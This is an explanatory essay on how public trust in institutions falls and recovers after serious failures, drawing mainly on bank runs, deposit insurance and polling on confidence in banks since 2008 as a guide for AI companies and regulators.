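# How public trust in AI institutions breaks and recovers after serious failures

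## What trust in an institution means and how it is measured

Public trust in an institution is people's willingness to depend on an organisation that they cannot fully check or control. People rarely think about this trust when they keep their salaries in a bank or board an aircraft, but a serious failure can change it quickly. Gallup's polling analysis *Trust in Banks Recovers Nearly 20 Years After Crisis* (2026) reports that after the 2008 financial crisis, confidence in banks fell within a year in the hardest-hit countries and took more than a decade to return. People now depend in much the same way on AI institutions, meaning the companies that develop advanced AI and the public bodies that regulate or test it. These institutions are young, so forecasts of how trust in them would respond to a disaster have to rely on older cases.

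Banks are probably the best of those cases. Depositors cannot inspect a bank's loans, they need the bank every day to pay the rent and buy food, and polls have tracked public confidence through many bank failures. The figures in Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Banks Low but Rising* (2015) begin in 1979, so they cover the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, when many US mortgage lenders failed, and the crash of 2008. For large technology companies, the same kind of record begins only in 2020, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. The comparison is imperfect. Public deposit insurance guarantees most depositors their money back, up to a limit, if the bank fails, and chatbot users have nothing similar. An AI failure could also hurt people who never chose to use the product, although the same could be said of bank failures and the taxpayers who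 paid for the bailouts.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers disagree about how to define trust, but one definition has long dominated. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Vulnerability is important because it means the person has something to lose. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but does not trust the weather under this definition because there is no other party to depend on. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Employees who can predict that their boss will punish whoever brings bad news keep it to themselves.

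Trustworthiness is how well a party deserves people's dependence, and people can trust a party more or less than it deserves. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people work with machines, gives an example of each. The automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See call the first error overtrust and the second distrust. A poll alone can show that trust fell after a scandal, but not whether the fall was unfair to the institution or an overdue correction.

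Reliance is a behaviour, such as keeping a deposit in a bank or acting on an AI's answer. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which they treat as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust an automatic system and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or setting it up is more trouble than it is worth. Mayer and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which people cooperate with someone they do not trust, either because a powerful manager would punish any cheating or because they have no alternative.

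Their explanation is a threshold rule. People weigh their trust in the other party against the risk they see in the situation, and they rely on that party only if the trust is greater. This means reliance can change while trust stays the same. Deposit insurance lowers the risk, so a customer who thinks bankers are dishonest may sensibly keep money in the bank. Likewise, someone with a low opinion of an AI company may use its chatbot to plan a holiday but refuse to use it for a tax return.

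### The three grounds of trust

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier theories of why people trust one party more than another, some of which listed as many as ten factors, and reduced the factors to three.

Ability is skill in a particular domain. A bank may process payments flawlessly but judge mortgage risk badly, and building an excellent coding assistant does not show that a company can keep its systems secure.

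Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person who trusts it, apart from any profit. The 1995 article gives the example of a mentor who helps a protégé for no reward. The concept fits a large company rather awkwardly, since few customers think their bank feels affection for them, but people do form views on whether a firm cares what happens to its users.

Integrity means that the trusted party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. A firm that consistently put profit above everything else would still lack integrity to anyone who rejected that principle. People judge integrity from past conduct, whether words match actions, and what credible third parties report.

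Serious doubt about an institution's ability, benevolence or integrity can be enough to undermine trust. People also differ in their general readiness to trust others, so two customers with the same information can reach different conclusions. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most at the start of a relationship, before anyone has evidence of benevolence, and benevolence to matter more as the parties get to know each other. If that is right, most of the public may never get past the early stage with an AI company, because they know it through news reports and public statements, which bear mostly on its honesty.

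Each outcome then affects how people see the three grounds for trust, so the public's explanation of a failure matters as much as the damage. A competence failure is harm that people attribute to a lack of skill or care, and it counts against ability. An integrity failure is harm that people attribute to dishonesty or to putting profit before others' safety, and it counts against integrity and benevolence. People can reclassify the same act as facts come out. For instance, employees may doubt the integrity of a manager who reverses an earlier decision, then drop the doubt when they learn that a superior ordered the reversal.

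This theory describes trust between two specific parties inside an organisation, such as an employee and a supervisor, and Mayer and colleagues warned that it might not hold elsewhere. Applying it to millions of people and a bank, or an AI company, extends it beyond that setting. The three grounds are useful for sorting the reasons people give, but less reliable for predicting what a whole population will do.

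### Product, firm and regulator

Mayer and colleagues also insisted that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "trust them to do what?" With institutions, the first difficulty is knowing whom or what people have in mind. A bank customer trusts the product when she expects her card to work, the firm when she expects the bank to admit a mistake on her account, and the regulator when she expects officials to notice before she does that the bank is running short of money. For an AI company, trusting the product might mean relying on a chatbot's summary when signing a lease. Trusting the firm might mean believing that it keeps conversations private, and trusting the regulator might mean believing that a public body would stop the release of a dangerous model.

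Trust in the product fits the 1995 definition less well than the other kinds of trust do, because the definition requires a party that people perceive as acting of its own will. Lee and See extend the idea to machines, arguing that people respond to technology socially. This extension seems easier to accept for chatbots, which talk back, than it did for autopilots.

Survey answers differ depending on which institution people are asked about. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and financial supervisor, surveys households every year. According to DNB's *Trust in Dutch financial sector solid despite growing concern about health* (2025), 70% had fairly high or very high trust in DNB itself. The figure for financial institutions that year was 52%, according to DNB's *Trust in financial sector increases* (2026). Households may rate DNB more favourably because it runs the survey,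 but politeness seems unlikely to explain the whole 18-point gap.

People also tend to think better of their own provider than of the industry. European Pensions' *Public confidence in Dutch pension funds sees sharpest drop, DNB finds* (2025) reported that in the 2025 Dutch survey, 51% of households were confident that pension funds in general could meet their commitments, while 57% were confident in their own fund. Similarly, people could easily keep a good opinion of the chatbot they use while telling a pollster that they don't trust AI companies.

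### Asking people and watching them

Mayer and colleagues wanted trust to be studied in two ways. Researchers have to ask people how willing they are to be vulnerable to measure trust itself, and record what people do to measure the risks they take, since stating an intention to act is not the same as acting.

Surveys can cover everyone, including people who have never been customers, and pollsters can repeat the same question for decades. But respondents don't have to act on their answers. Gallup's main American poll on institutions takes place once a year, so it can largely miss a drop in trust that begins in August and reverses by May. In some countries people may also be afraid to answer honestly. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) reports that a median of 62% of people in autocracies have confidence in their national government, against 47% in liberal democracies. Gallup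 concedes that fear of speaking freely may account for part of this gap, but doubts that it explains all of it, because people in the same autocracies are much less positive about their elections. In some countries the subject is too sensitive for Gallup to ask about at all.

Behaviour is useful evidence of trust because people who withdraw money or cancel a subscription have something at stake, and a company can count these decisions daily. But the decisions are hard to interpret. A depositor may leave for a better interest rate, and a subscriber because the price went up. Others stay because of insurance, because moving is a nuisance, or because their employer chose the software. Behaviour can also exaggerate distrust. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once because each fears the others will empty the bank first, so even someone who believes the bank is sound has a reason to withdraw.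 Customer counts also leave out people who were never customers, which for AI includes many of the people a failure might harm.

Mayer and colleagues recommend looking at how closely people monitor the other party, because those who monitor more closely are taking less risk on it. A user who keeps the subscription but now verifies every answer has lost trust, and cancellation figures do not show that loss.

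### How much the wording matters

Well-run surveys can give very different answers for the same institution in the same year. Gallup has two separate series on American confidence in banks. One is part of its World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. The interviewer asks "do you have confidence in each of the following, or not?" and the list includes "financial institutions or banks", according to IHSN's catalogue entry *Gallup World Poll 2013, June* (2019). The other is the annual US poll, whose wording and results are in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). Respondents to that poll choose between a great deal of confidence, quite a lot, some, or very little, and Gallup's headline figure counts only the top two answers.

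| | World Poll | Annual US poll |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "Financial institutions or banks" | "Banks" |
| Answers on offer | Yes or no | A great deal, quite a lot, some, very little |
| Answers that count as confidence | Yes | A great deal, quite a lot |
| US result for 2025 | About 62% | 30% |

The World Poll figure comes from ABA Banking Journal's *Survey* (2026), a report in the American Bankers Association's magazine. A journalist could quote Gallup correctly and write either that most Americans trust their banks, using the first number, or that fewer than a third do, using the second.

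Neither timing nor chance explains the gap. The World Poll interviewed 1,000 American adults in June and July 2025, according to FOX 29's *New poll shows where global confidence in key institutions stands*, and the annual poll took place that June. The margin of error was 4.4 points for the World Poll's US sample in 2024, according to Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* (2025), and 4 points for the annual poll in 2026. With margins like these, chance could account for a difference of about 6 points, but the actual difference is 32.

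Most of the gap probably comes from people who answer "some". In June 2026, 10% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in banks, 18% quite a lot, 44% some and 26% very little. Gallup's annual headline figure counts only the first two groups, so it was 28%. It would have been 72% with "some" included. The "some" group hardly changes in size (it was 45% in 2015), so its share was probably similar in 2025. In that case, a World Poll figure of 62% is about what one would expect if roughly three in four people in that group say yes when the only choices are yes and no. The broader phrase "financial institutions or banks" may also shift some answers, though the direction is unclear.

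People with "some" confidence in banks presumably still have bank accounts, so the yes/no question may be a better guide to everyday reliance, and the stricter count to goodwill. The two measures also detect different losses of confidence. The strict count falls when someone moves from "quite a lot" to "some", even if the yes/no figure stays the same, but it misses a move from "some" to "very little".

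A headline confidence figure can hide much of the change in public opinion. Between June 2025 and June 2026, Gallup's headline figure for large technology companies fell by 4 points, from 24% to 20%, while the share of people with very little confidence or none rose by 9 points, from 32% to 41%. The right comparison for the 20% is the 28% that banks received in the same poll. Comparing it with the 62% that banks received in the World Poll makes the technology industry look far worse.

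## Why depositors pull their money out, and which ones do

Polls track trust over months or years, but withdrawals can empty a bank in a day, even if depositors' opinion of the bank has hardly changed. The standard explanation is an economic model from 1983, reprinted as *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 2000). In the model, the same deposit contract can lead to either normal banking or a run, depending on what depositors expect each other to do.

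### The arithmetic of a run

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) reduces the model to an example in which 100 depositors each put $1 into a bank. The bank invests the $100 in loans, which are worth $2 per dollar invested if it holds them to the end but only $1 if it has to sell them early. Of the depositors, 25 will need their money early and 75 will be able to wait. Nobody knows at the start who will be in which group, and the bank cannot check later, since anyone can claim to have an emergency.

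Without a bank, people would hold the loans themselves and get $1 if they needed the money early or $2 if they could wait. The bank offers $1.28 to those who withdraw early and about $1.81 to those who wait. The average payout is lower ($1.68 instead of $1.75), but cautious people accept that to get more when they need money early, much as they accept an insurance premium. Diamond values a payment of c dollars at 1 − 1/c, so each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. The bank's offer scores 0.391 and the loans alone score 0.375. No other deal the bank can afford scores higher.

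The bank can keep its promise if only the 25 people with a real need withdraw early. It sells $32 of loans to pay them (25 × $1.28), the remaining $68 doubles to $136, and each of the 75 patient depositors gets $1.81. A patient depositor who expects this has no reason to withdraw early.

But suppose she expects more people to leave. Each early withdrawal uses up $1.28 of loans that would have grown to $2.56, and so takes more out of the final pot than the $1.81 that the person leaving would have collected by waiting. If a fraction f of depositors withdraws early, each person who waits receives:

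2 × (1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f)

She does better by leaving once this amount falls below $1.28. Multiplying both sides by (1 − f) gives 2 − 2.56f < 1.28 − 1.28f, or f > 0.5625.

| Depositors who withdraw early | Loans left | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $68.00 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $48.80 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $28.32 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $27.04 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $10.40 | $0.69 |
| 79 | none | nothing |

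A patient depositor should stay if she expects 56 people to withdraw and run if she expects 57, even though the loans are equally good in both cases. A run happens if everyone expects one, but only the 25 leave if everyone expects only them to leave.

Small doubts do not start a run in this model, because depositors would have to go from expecting 25 withdrawals to expecting more than 56. That takes an event that nearly everyone sees and knows that others have seen. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. People who know the story is wrong may still withdraw because they expect others to believe it. He also thinks it makes sense for a bank to have a large lobby or fast tellers, because people who see a queue in the street may conclude that a run has begun.

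The loans in this example never go bad, so the run destroys a sound bank, which seems to be rare in practice. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used large language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual US banks between 1863 and 1934. Strong banks suffered runs, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but seldom failed as a result. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of runs ended in failure.

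The runs that best match the model are 53 that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. Only 11% of those banks failed, and they were already weak or fraudulent. The figure is rough because it represents only about six banks, but it counts against the idea that rumour alone often makes healthy banks fail. Many strong banks survived by paying everyone who asked, borrowing from other banks or getting new money from their owners. Even so, deposits and loans at the banks that survived a run shrank by about 7% of the bank's earlier assets and stayed lower for more than four years. The model therefore seems to explain well why people rush to withdraw, but it is less useful for predicting which banks fail.

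### Who runs

In Diamond's model, depositors differ only in when they need their money, but real depositors also differ in how much they have at the bank, how long they have been customers and whom they know there. Economists have used records from a few banks to see which depositors left.

In March 2001 the largest co-operative bank in the Indian state of Gujarat failed after lending recklessly to stockbrokers. Depositors then ran for three days on a smaller co-operative bank in the same city. That bank was solvent, had no money in the stock market and had lent the failed bank only 0.001% of its assets. *Understanding Bank Runs* (Iyer and Puri, 2012) uses the smaller bank's records of every withdrawal, timed to the minute.

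*A Tale of Two Runs* (Iyer, Puri and Ryan, 2016) studies another bank in the city that had two runs. The first was in the same week of 2001, when the bank was sound, and the second was in early 2009, when it was insolvent, mainly because two very large loans had gone bad. *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2018) uses daily balances for every account at an American bank with about $2 billion in assets, from 2006 until it failed. It focuses on the bank's last year, which began when its regulator publicly ordered it to fix its problems.

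| Run | State of the bank | Size of the data | What counts as running | Extra chance of running if over the insurance limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2001 (Iyer and Puri) | Solvent | 10,691 depositors | Taking out more than 75% within three days | 33 points |
| India, 2001 (Iyer and colleagues) | Solvent | 23,729 depositors | Taking out at least 50% within a week | 9 points |
| India, 2009 (Iyer and colleagues) | Insolvent | 29,852 depositors | Taking out at least 50% within a week | 21 points |
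| US, final year (Martin and colleagues) | Failing | 30,342 accounts | Balance falls by at least 75% and stays down for two months | 18 points |

The last column compares depositors above the insurance limit with those below it, for current and savings accounts. The definitions differ, so the sizes of the gaps are not strictly comparable, but their direction is the same in every run.

Only about 3% of customers with current or savings accounts ran at the bank that Iyer and Puri studied, and about 4% did in each of the two runs at the other Indian bank. The people who ran had large balances, so the bank with two runs lost 11% of its current and savings deposits in the worst week of 2001 and 25% in the worst week of 2009. The tipping point in Diamond's example is therefore better read as a share of the money than as a share of the people.

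At the bank in the 2012 study, customers with larger balances were more likely to run. About 35% of those above the insurance limit ran (41 of 116), compared with 2.5% of those below it (266 of 10,575), although the first figure comes from a small group. Most of the runners were therefore insured. Among insured customers, those who ran had an average balance of about 22,900 rupees, compared with about 2,750 for those who stayed.

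Insured people had some reason to worry. When an Indian bank came close to failing, the central bank froze it while deciding what to do, and customers could usually withdraw only 1,000 rupees (about $25). Someone with 2,000 rupees in the bank could live with that more easily than someone with 90,000. Iyer and colleagues found no sudden jump in withdrawals at the insurance limit in 2009. The chance of running seems to have climbed with the balance, which makes sense because someone just above the limit has only a few uninsured rupees at risk.

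At the American bank, the gap between insured and uninsured customers widened as the news got worse, from 2.5 points in the calm of 2006 to 7 points just after the 2008 crisis and 18 points in the final year. Uninsured customers who left also tended to take insured money with them. Someone with $300,000 could have moved $50,000 and kept the rest fully insured, but Martin and colleagues found that many cut their balance to below half the insurance limit or emptied the account.

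At all three banks, customers with older accounts were less likely to pull their money out. In the American data, so were people whose salary went straight into the account. Part of the reason may be that moving an account is inconvenient.

In the 2001 run examined in the 2012 study, customers who had borrowed from the bank were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to run, a large difference when only 3% ran overall. Indian rules did not generally let borrowers set their savings against their debts if the bank failed, and people who had already repaid their loans were also less likely to run, so the hope of offsetting debts probably does not explain the difference. Customers who took their first loan after the run had behaved much like everyone else during it, so borrowers were probably not just calmer people. Iyer and Puri conclude that borrowing either taught customers something about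 the bank or gave them a relationship they did not want to lose.

The bank with two runs helps to choose between these explanations. Its borrowers were 1.2 percentage points less likely than others to run in 2001, when the bank was sound, and 4.7 points more likely in 2009, when it was insolvent. Employees and their families went from 2.5 points less likely to 1.9 points more likely. Inside knowledge can explain that reversal, but loyalty cannot. The central bank had audited the bank in November 2008 and kept the result secret, yet balances fell by 16% before newspapers reported the regulator's restrictions in late January. Staff withdrew first, followed by uninsured customers and borrowers. Around the time of the audit, staff were about four times as likely as other customers to take out half their balance on a given day.

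The effect of having a loan barely changed when Iyer and colleagues accounted for differences in education and attention to the news. Their survey of 4,634 of the depositors did find that business people and regular newspaper readers were more likely to run. The pattern also held among the more than 10,000 people who had accounts in both years, so a change in the bank's customers does not explain the reversal.

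Long-standing customers, by contrast, were less likely to withdraw their money in both runs, whether or not the bank was sound. This helped keep a sound bank open in 2001. In 2009, staying was a mistake for anyone who needed the money soon, because in May the central bank put the bank into receivership and limited each customer's withdrawals to 1,000 rupees, and insurance claims took a long time. Borrowers' and employees' behaviour reflected the bank's actual trustworthiness much more closely than its oldest customers' behaviour did.

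**Social ties.** Indian banks usually asked a new customer to bring an introduction from an existing one, so the records partly show who knew whom. Iyer and Puri borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to estimate how diseases spread. A customer had a 2.8% chance of running if nobody in her network had run, and contact with a neighbour who had run raised the chance to about 6%. When people with the same introducer ran, about 35% of them stood next to each other in the queue, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Several households ran in some apartment buildings and none in others.

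Friends and neighbours also tend to be similar, which could produce the same pattern even if nobody copied anyone else. To check, the economists interviewed 282 depositors. After they allowed for age, education and wealth, the effect of the introducer network held up well, but the neighbourhood effect became too uncertain to rely on. Similarity does not easily explain the timing in the queue, which suggests that people talked to each other and then went to the bank together.

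The interviewers also asked depositors why they had withdrawn or stayed. Every depositor listed trust in the bank as an important factor, so that answer does little to separate the two groups. Six months after the run, only 6.5% of those who had withdrawn had more in their accounts than before it, although the bank had been sound all along and had paid everyone. When asked where they would put the money they had taken out, 85% of them chose a government-owned bank.

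### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

The banks in all of these runs had some time, but Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology start-ups and their investors, had less than two days. Its assets had grown from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of its review of the failure. Much of the new money went into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

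On Wednesday 8 March, after the stock market closed, the bank announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. This was the kind of signal Diamond describes, since every customer could see it and knew that the others could too. On Thursday 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. On Friday 10 March California's financial regulator closed the bank.

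Iyer and Puri note that customers of the mortgage lender IndyMac, which failed in July 2008, took out about $1.3 billion over 11 business days. Silicon Valley Bank lost $40 billion that Thursday, an average of about $1.7 billion an hour over 24 hours, so it lost more in an average hour than IndyMac did in its whole run.

About $1 billion of IndyMac's $19 billion in deposits, or roughly 5%, may have been above the insurance limit. At Silicon Valley Bank the share was about 94%, because start-ups kept their payroll and the money they had raised from investors there. Nearly all of its deposits belonged to the kind of customer who is most likely to run. Many of these customers shared investors, some of whom told them to withdraw. Indian depositors who shared an introducer had also withdrawn their money together.

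Phones also let depositors withdraw money faster. The bank in the 2012 study had no online banking or cash machines, so in 2001 its customers had to queue during opening hours, from 10:30 to 4:00. The 307 runners from its current and savings accounts left at about one every three minutes. The queue limited how fast money could leave, even if it also alarmed people who saw it. A finance director with a phone can move millions of dollars in a minute at any hour, and can learn from social media that others are doing so. CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs* reports that the Fed's review blamed social media for a run that took hours, whereas runs in 2008 had taken days.

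It is hard to say how much of the speed came from the technology. Online banking was already common in 2008, when IndyMac's run took 11 business days, so instant withdrawals alone are clearly not enough to cause a run as fast as Silicon Valley Bank's. The uninsured balances gave customers the motive, and phones and social media probably let them act on it within hours instead of days. The bank was also weak. The Federal Reserve admits that its supervisors underestimated the failings in the bank's governance, cash reserves and handling of interest-rate risk. In that respect Silicon Valley Bank resembles the weak banks that failed before 1934 more than the sound one in Diamond's example.

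### How a guarantee stops a run

On Sunday 12 March the US government promised that all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would get all their money the next day, including amounts above the insurance limit. Diamond's example shows why such a promise works. Suppose the government guarantees $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and $1.81 to anyone who waits, however many people withdraw. A patient depositor then gets $1.81 by waiting even if the other 99 withdraw, so she and all the other patient depositors wait. If the bank's loans are good, the guarantee prevents the run and the government pays nothing.

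A deposit guarantee works only if people believe it. A private insurer might fail in the same panic unless it kept a huge reserve idle, whereas a government can raise the money through taxes if it has to pay. Diamond also prefers a guarantee written into law to emergency help that officials might not give. Support from other firms is less convincing. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, eleven large banks deposited $30 billion at First Republic, another Californian bank, but it was still in danger weeks later.

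A bank can also protect itself by suspending withdrawals, as American banks often did before deposit insurance existed. If it pays only the first 25 people, the other 75 know that their $1.81 is safe and have no reason to run. But the number of real emergencies varies, so if 35 people need their money early, 10 of them go without.

Deposit insurance reduces withdrawals but does not stop them. In the 2009 run in India, customers below the insurance limit still withdrew almost a fifth of their money on average, probably because they knew that claims took a long time. American insurance pays much faster, and customers of a bank that closes on a Friday have their insured money by Monday. At the American bank, a temporary government guarantee introduced during the 2008 crisis reduced withdrawals by nearly 10 percentage points, about as much as ordinary insurance did. The scheme was new and rather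 technical, so people do not seem to need years of experience with a guarantee before they rely on it.

Insurance can also hide a run. The American bank lost about a third of its deposits in its last year, but nearly $400 million of new money kept the total almost unchanged. About half of the new money arrived in the last 90 days, when public filings showed that the bank was close to failing. Most of the new depositors were other banks and credit unions, which had found its high interest rates on comparison websites and kept each deposit just under the $250,000 limit. They presumably had little trust in the bank and relied on the government's guarantee. Martin and colleagues found a similar shift towards insured deposits among more than 2,000 other American banks that regulators had taken action against. Anyone who judged such a bank by its total deposits would have missed both the run and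 the reason it did so little damage. This is one form of a familiar objection to deposit insurance, that it makes depositors careless and, as Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* notes, can encourage banks to take too much risk.

A guarantee may also affect how much trust people report in surveys. Knell and Stix (2015), in *Trust in Banks during Normal and Crisis Times*, used Austrian surveys to follow trust in banks through the global financial crisis. Trust fell considerably, but its lowest point was 60%, still higher than for many other institutions. They found that deposit insurance made trust more stable, and that extending it during the crisis softened the fall, as did the absence of any Austrian bank collapse. Those two influences are difficult to separate, since a government that guarantees deposits also makes collapses less likely. It is also unclear how much of the remaining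 trust was in the banks themselves, since people who trust their bank because the state will repay them if it fails are mostly trusting the state.

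## How far trust in banks fell and how long it took to return

In most of the countries where the 2008 crisis did the most damage, trust in banks fell well below the Austrian low of 60%. Gallup's 2026 analysis covered 25 countries whose stock markets lost the most value, relative to the size of the economy, between 2006 and 2009, and whose economies shrank after the crash. Gallup tracked answers to its World Poll's yes/no question on "financial institutions or banks" and reported the median, the figure for the middle country when all 25 are ranked.

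In the median country, 57% of people had confidence in banks before the crisis, 40% in 2009 and 37% in 2012. The figure climbed to 56% in 2020, stayed there for several years and then jumped to a new high of 63% in 2025. Between 2012 and 2020, confidence rose about 2.4 points a year. At that pace, it takes about seven years to regain the 17 points lost by 2009, and the recovery began only three years after that loss.

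In the rest of the world, confidence in banks rose between 2008 and 2011. People there presumably saw the same headlines about Wall Street, so the loss of trust seems to have come more from local damage than from a worldwide change in opinion about banks. Confidence in the 25 countries caught up with the rest only in 2025.

A separate survey by the polling firm GlobeScan supports the timing. It asks people in 33 markets how well industries meet their responsibilities to society. According to GlobeScan's *Banks and Finance*, the score for banks turned negative after the crisis, has been above the average for all industries since 2020 and reached its highest level in 2025.

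### What the median hides

A median does not reflect how high or low confidence is in countries far from the middle. If confidence in Greek banks had dropped from 13% to zero in 2012, Gallup's median would still have been 37%. The middle country can also change from year to year, so the curve may not match the trend in any single country.

Gallup also compared each country's 2025 figure with its peak in 2006 or 2007. Of the 24 countries it sorted this way, eight were at least five points above the old peak, including Germany, Italy and Japan. Seven were within five points of it, and nine were at least five points below. With about 1,000 interviews per country, chance can produce a five-point difference between two years, so a country could easily belong in a neighbouring group. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 14 points or more, which Belgium, Spain, Greece and the United States all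 had.

Confidence in Ireland's banks fell by 43 percentage points between 2008 and 2009, the largest one-year drop that Gallup has recorded in any country, and reached 13% in 2011. The banking sector had lost nearly 75% of its stock market value, and the economy shrank by 9%. By 2025 confidence was back to 64%, roughly its level before the crash. This gain of 51 points in 14 years, or about 3.6 a year, was one of the best recoveries.

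In the United States, confidence in banks was 76% just before the recession and about 62% in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal. *European Countries Lead World in Distrust of Banks* (Crabtree, 2013) reported that it was 37% in 2012. Confidence therefore fell about 39 points, then rose 25 over the next 13 years, or 1.9 a year. Ireland now has almost the same level of confidence as the United States, but only Ireland counts as recovered, because Americans started from a higher level. It isn't obvious that confidence should return to 76%, since banks were then making many of the loans that later went bad.

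Spain, Greece and Belgium went through a second crisis, when several eurozone governments and their banks ran into trouble together. Confidence in Spanish banks fell from 36% in spring 2009, when the country was already in a deep recession, to 17% in June 2012, according to Sonnenschein's *EU Residents' Confidence in Banks Sinks*. *Europeans Give Banks Little Credit* (Loschky and Ray, 2014) reports that it was 11% in 2013 and 9% in 2014, even though Spain had by then left its bailout programme. In Belgium, confidence fell by 10 points in the survey after the government nationalised Dexia, one of the country's largest banks. About four in ten Greeks had confidence in their banks in 2005 and nearly two in ten in 2011, according to Gallup (2011). The figure for 2012 was 13%.

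The 2012 low in the main curve therefore combines countries where trust had already passed its lowest point, such as Ireland, with countries where it was still falling, such as Spain. Ireland had 14 years to recover from its low by 2025, and Spain had at most 11.

Cyprus shows how much trust in banks depends on what happens to deposits. Confidence in its banks fell from 58% in 2011 to 37% in 2012, as the country headed for a bailout, and then to 11% in 2013. The 2013 bailout included a levy on deposits to help pay for it, unlike the earlier bailouts in Greece, Ireland and Spain. A year later confidence was still only 16%. Austria, by contrast, had extended its deposit insurance during the crisis.

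### The American record in more detail

On Gallup's stricter annual question, Americans' confidence in banks has recovered little. The share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in banks fell from 53% in 2004 to 41% in 2007 and 21% in 2012. It reached 38% in 2020 but was down to 28% in June 2026, so banks had regained only 7 of the 20 points they lost between 2007 and 2012.

The two American series conflict less than they appear to. *Americans' Confidence in Banks Up for First Time in Years* (Jacobe, 2013) put the share of people with little or no confidence at 28% in 2013, and the share was 27% in 2026. If neither end of the scale has moved much, the gain on the yes/no question probably came from people in the middle, who have "some" confidence. Perhaps a third of that group said yes in 2012, and about three-quarters did by 2025. Many of them seem to have switched from no to yes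 with some reluctance, which is a real change but hardly a return of enthusiasm.

Americans have also lost confidence in most other institutions, so average confidence in the 14 that Gallup has followed every year since 1993 gives a rough baseline for judging banks.

| Year | Banks | Average of 14 institutions | Banks compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 53% | 43% | +10 |
| 2007 | 41% | 32% | +9 |
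| 2012 | 21% | 34% | −13 |
| 2020 | 38% | 36% | +2 |
| 2026 | 28% | 27% | +1 |

Between 2004 and 2007, confidence in banks fell by 12 points, but the average across institutions fell by 11, so little of the decline was specific to banks. The crisis then lowered confidence in banks by 22 points relative to other institutions, and by 2020 they had regained about 15 of those points. Confidence in banks has since fallen from 38% to 28%, but almost all of that drop is again part of a general decline. Much of the remaining loss of confidence is therefore disenchantment with institutions of every kind, which a forecaster who looked only at the headline figure would mistake for Americans' lasting resentment of banks.

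The Financial Trust Index, run by the business schools of the University of Chicago and Northwestern University, averages the shares of Americans who trust banks, mutual funds, the stock market and large corporations. According to ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, the index rose from 22% at the end of 2008 to 28% at the end of 2018, with a second dip in 2011 and 2012. ProMarket attributes the dip to scandals over the manipulation of Libor, a benchmark interest rate, and over huge trading losses at JPMorgan. The JPMorgan losses became public only in 2012, so they cannot explain why trust was already falling in 2011. Gallup's polls were also at their lowest in this period.

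The index is weaker evidence that trust in banks recovered than its overall figure suggests. Trust in banks was 40% at the end of 2008 and 41% ten years later, so nearly all of the index's rise came from its other components. In 2019 the index reached a record 33.3%, but trust in banks stayed at 41%, according to ProMarket's *Americans Report Record Level of Trust in Banks and Big Corporations*. In the same survey, 58% of people trusted local banks and 38% trusted national ones. The index then slipped to 31.3% in December 2020, according to SSRS's *Chicago Booth/Kellogg School Financial Trust Index reveals highest level of anger*. The first survey came after the crash, so the index cannot show how much trust the crash destroyed.

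The American savings and loan crisis gives some idea of a normal pace of recovery. During that crisis and a recession, confidence in banks on Gallup's strict question fell from 51% in 1987 to 30% in October 1991. It took until 2004 to reach 53%, rising about 1.8 points a year for almost 13 years. In the 13 years after the 2012 low, confidence rose only 9 points. Gallup suggested in 2015 that a string of later scandals had slowed this second recovery.

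The savings and loan case also suggests that a recovery in trust is weak evidence that banks have become more trustworthy. Gallup attributes the recovery to economic growth in the 1990s and then to easier access to credit. Confidence therefore peaked during the lending boom that led to the 2008 crash, when many banks were probably becoming less trustworthy.

### What stays with people who lived through a crisis

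National trust figures can recover while people who lived through a crisis stay wary, because every year the polls add new adults who do not remember it. In *Does experience of banking crises affect trust in banks?*, Fungáčová, Kerola and Weill (2019) looked for this lasting wariness among 66,293 people in 52 countries who answered the World Values Survey, a large international study of attitudes, between 2010 and 2014. The economists matched each person's year of birth to a list of systemic banking crises since 1970, meaning crises that seriously distressed a country's banking system and forced the authorities to intervene on a large scale.

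They then compared people within the same country, allowing for sex, income, education, marital status and general trust in others. People who had lived through a systemic crisis were 5.2 percentage points less likely to have a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in banks. The effect on having a great deal of confidence was 2.9 points, compared with 2 points for generally trusting others. Longer crises reduced confidence more, but living through two crises had no larger effect than living through one. Currency crises had a weaker effect and stock market crashes had none.

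Trust fell mainly among people who were between 41 and 60 during the crisis, who probably had the most savings at risk. After crises with unusually large drops in economic output, people who were much younger at the time also lost trust.

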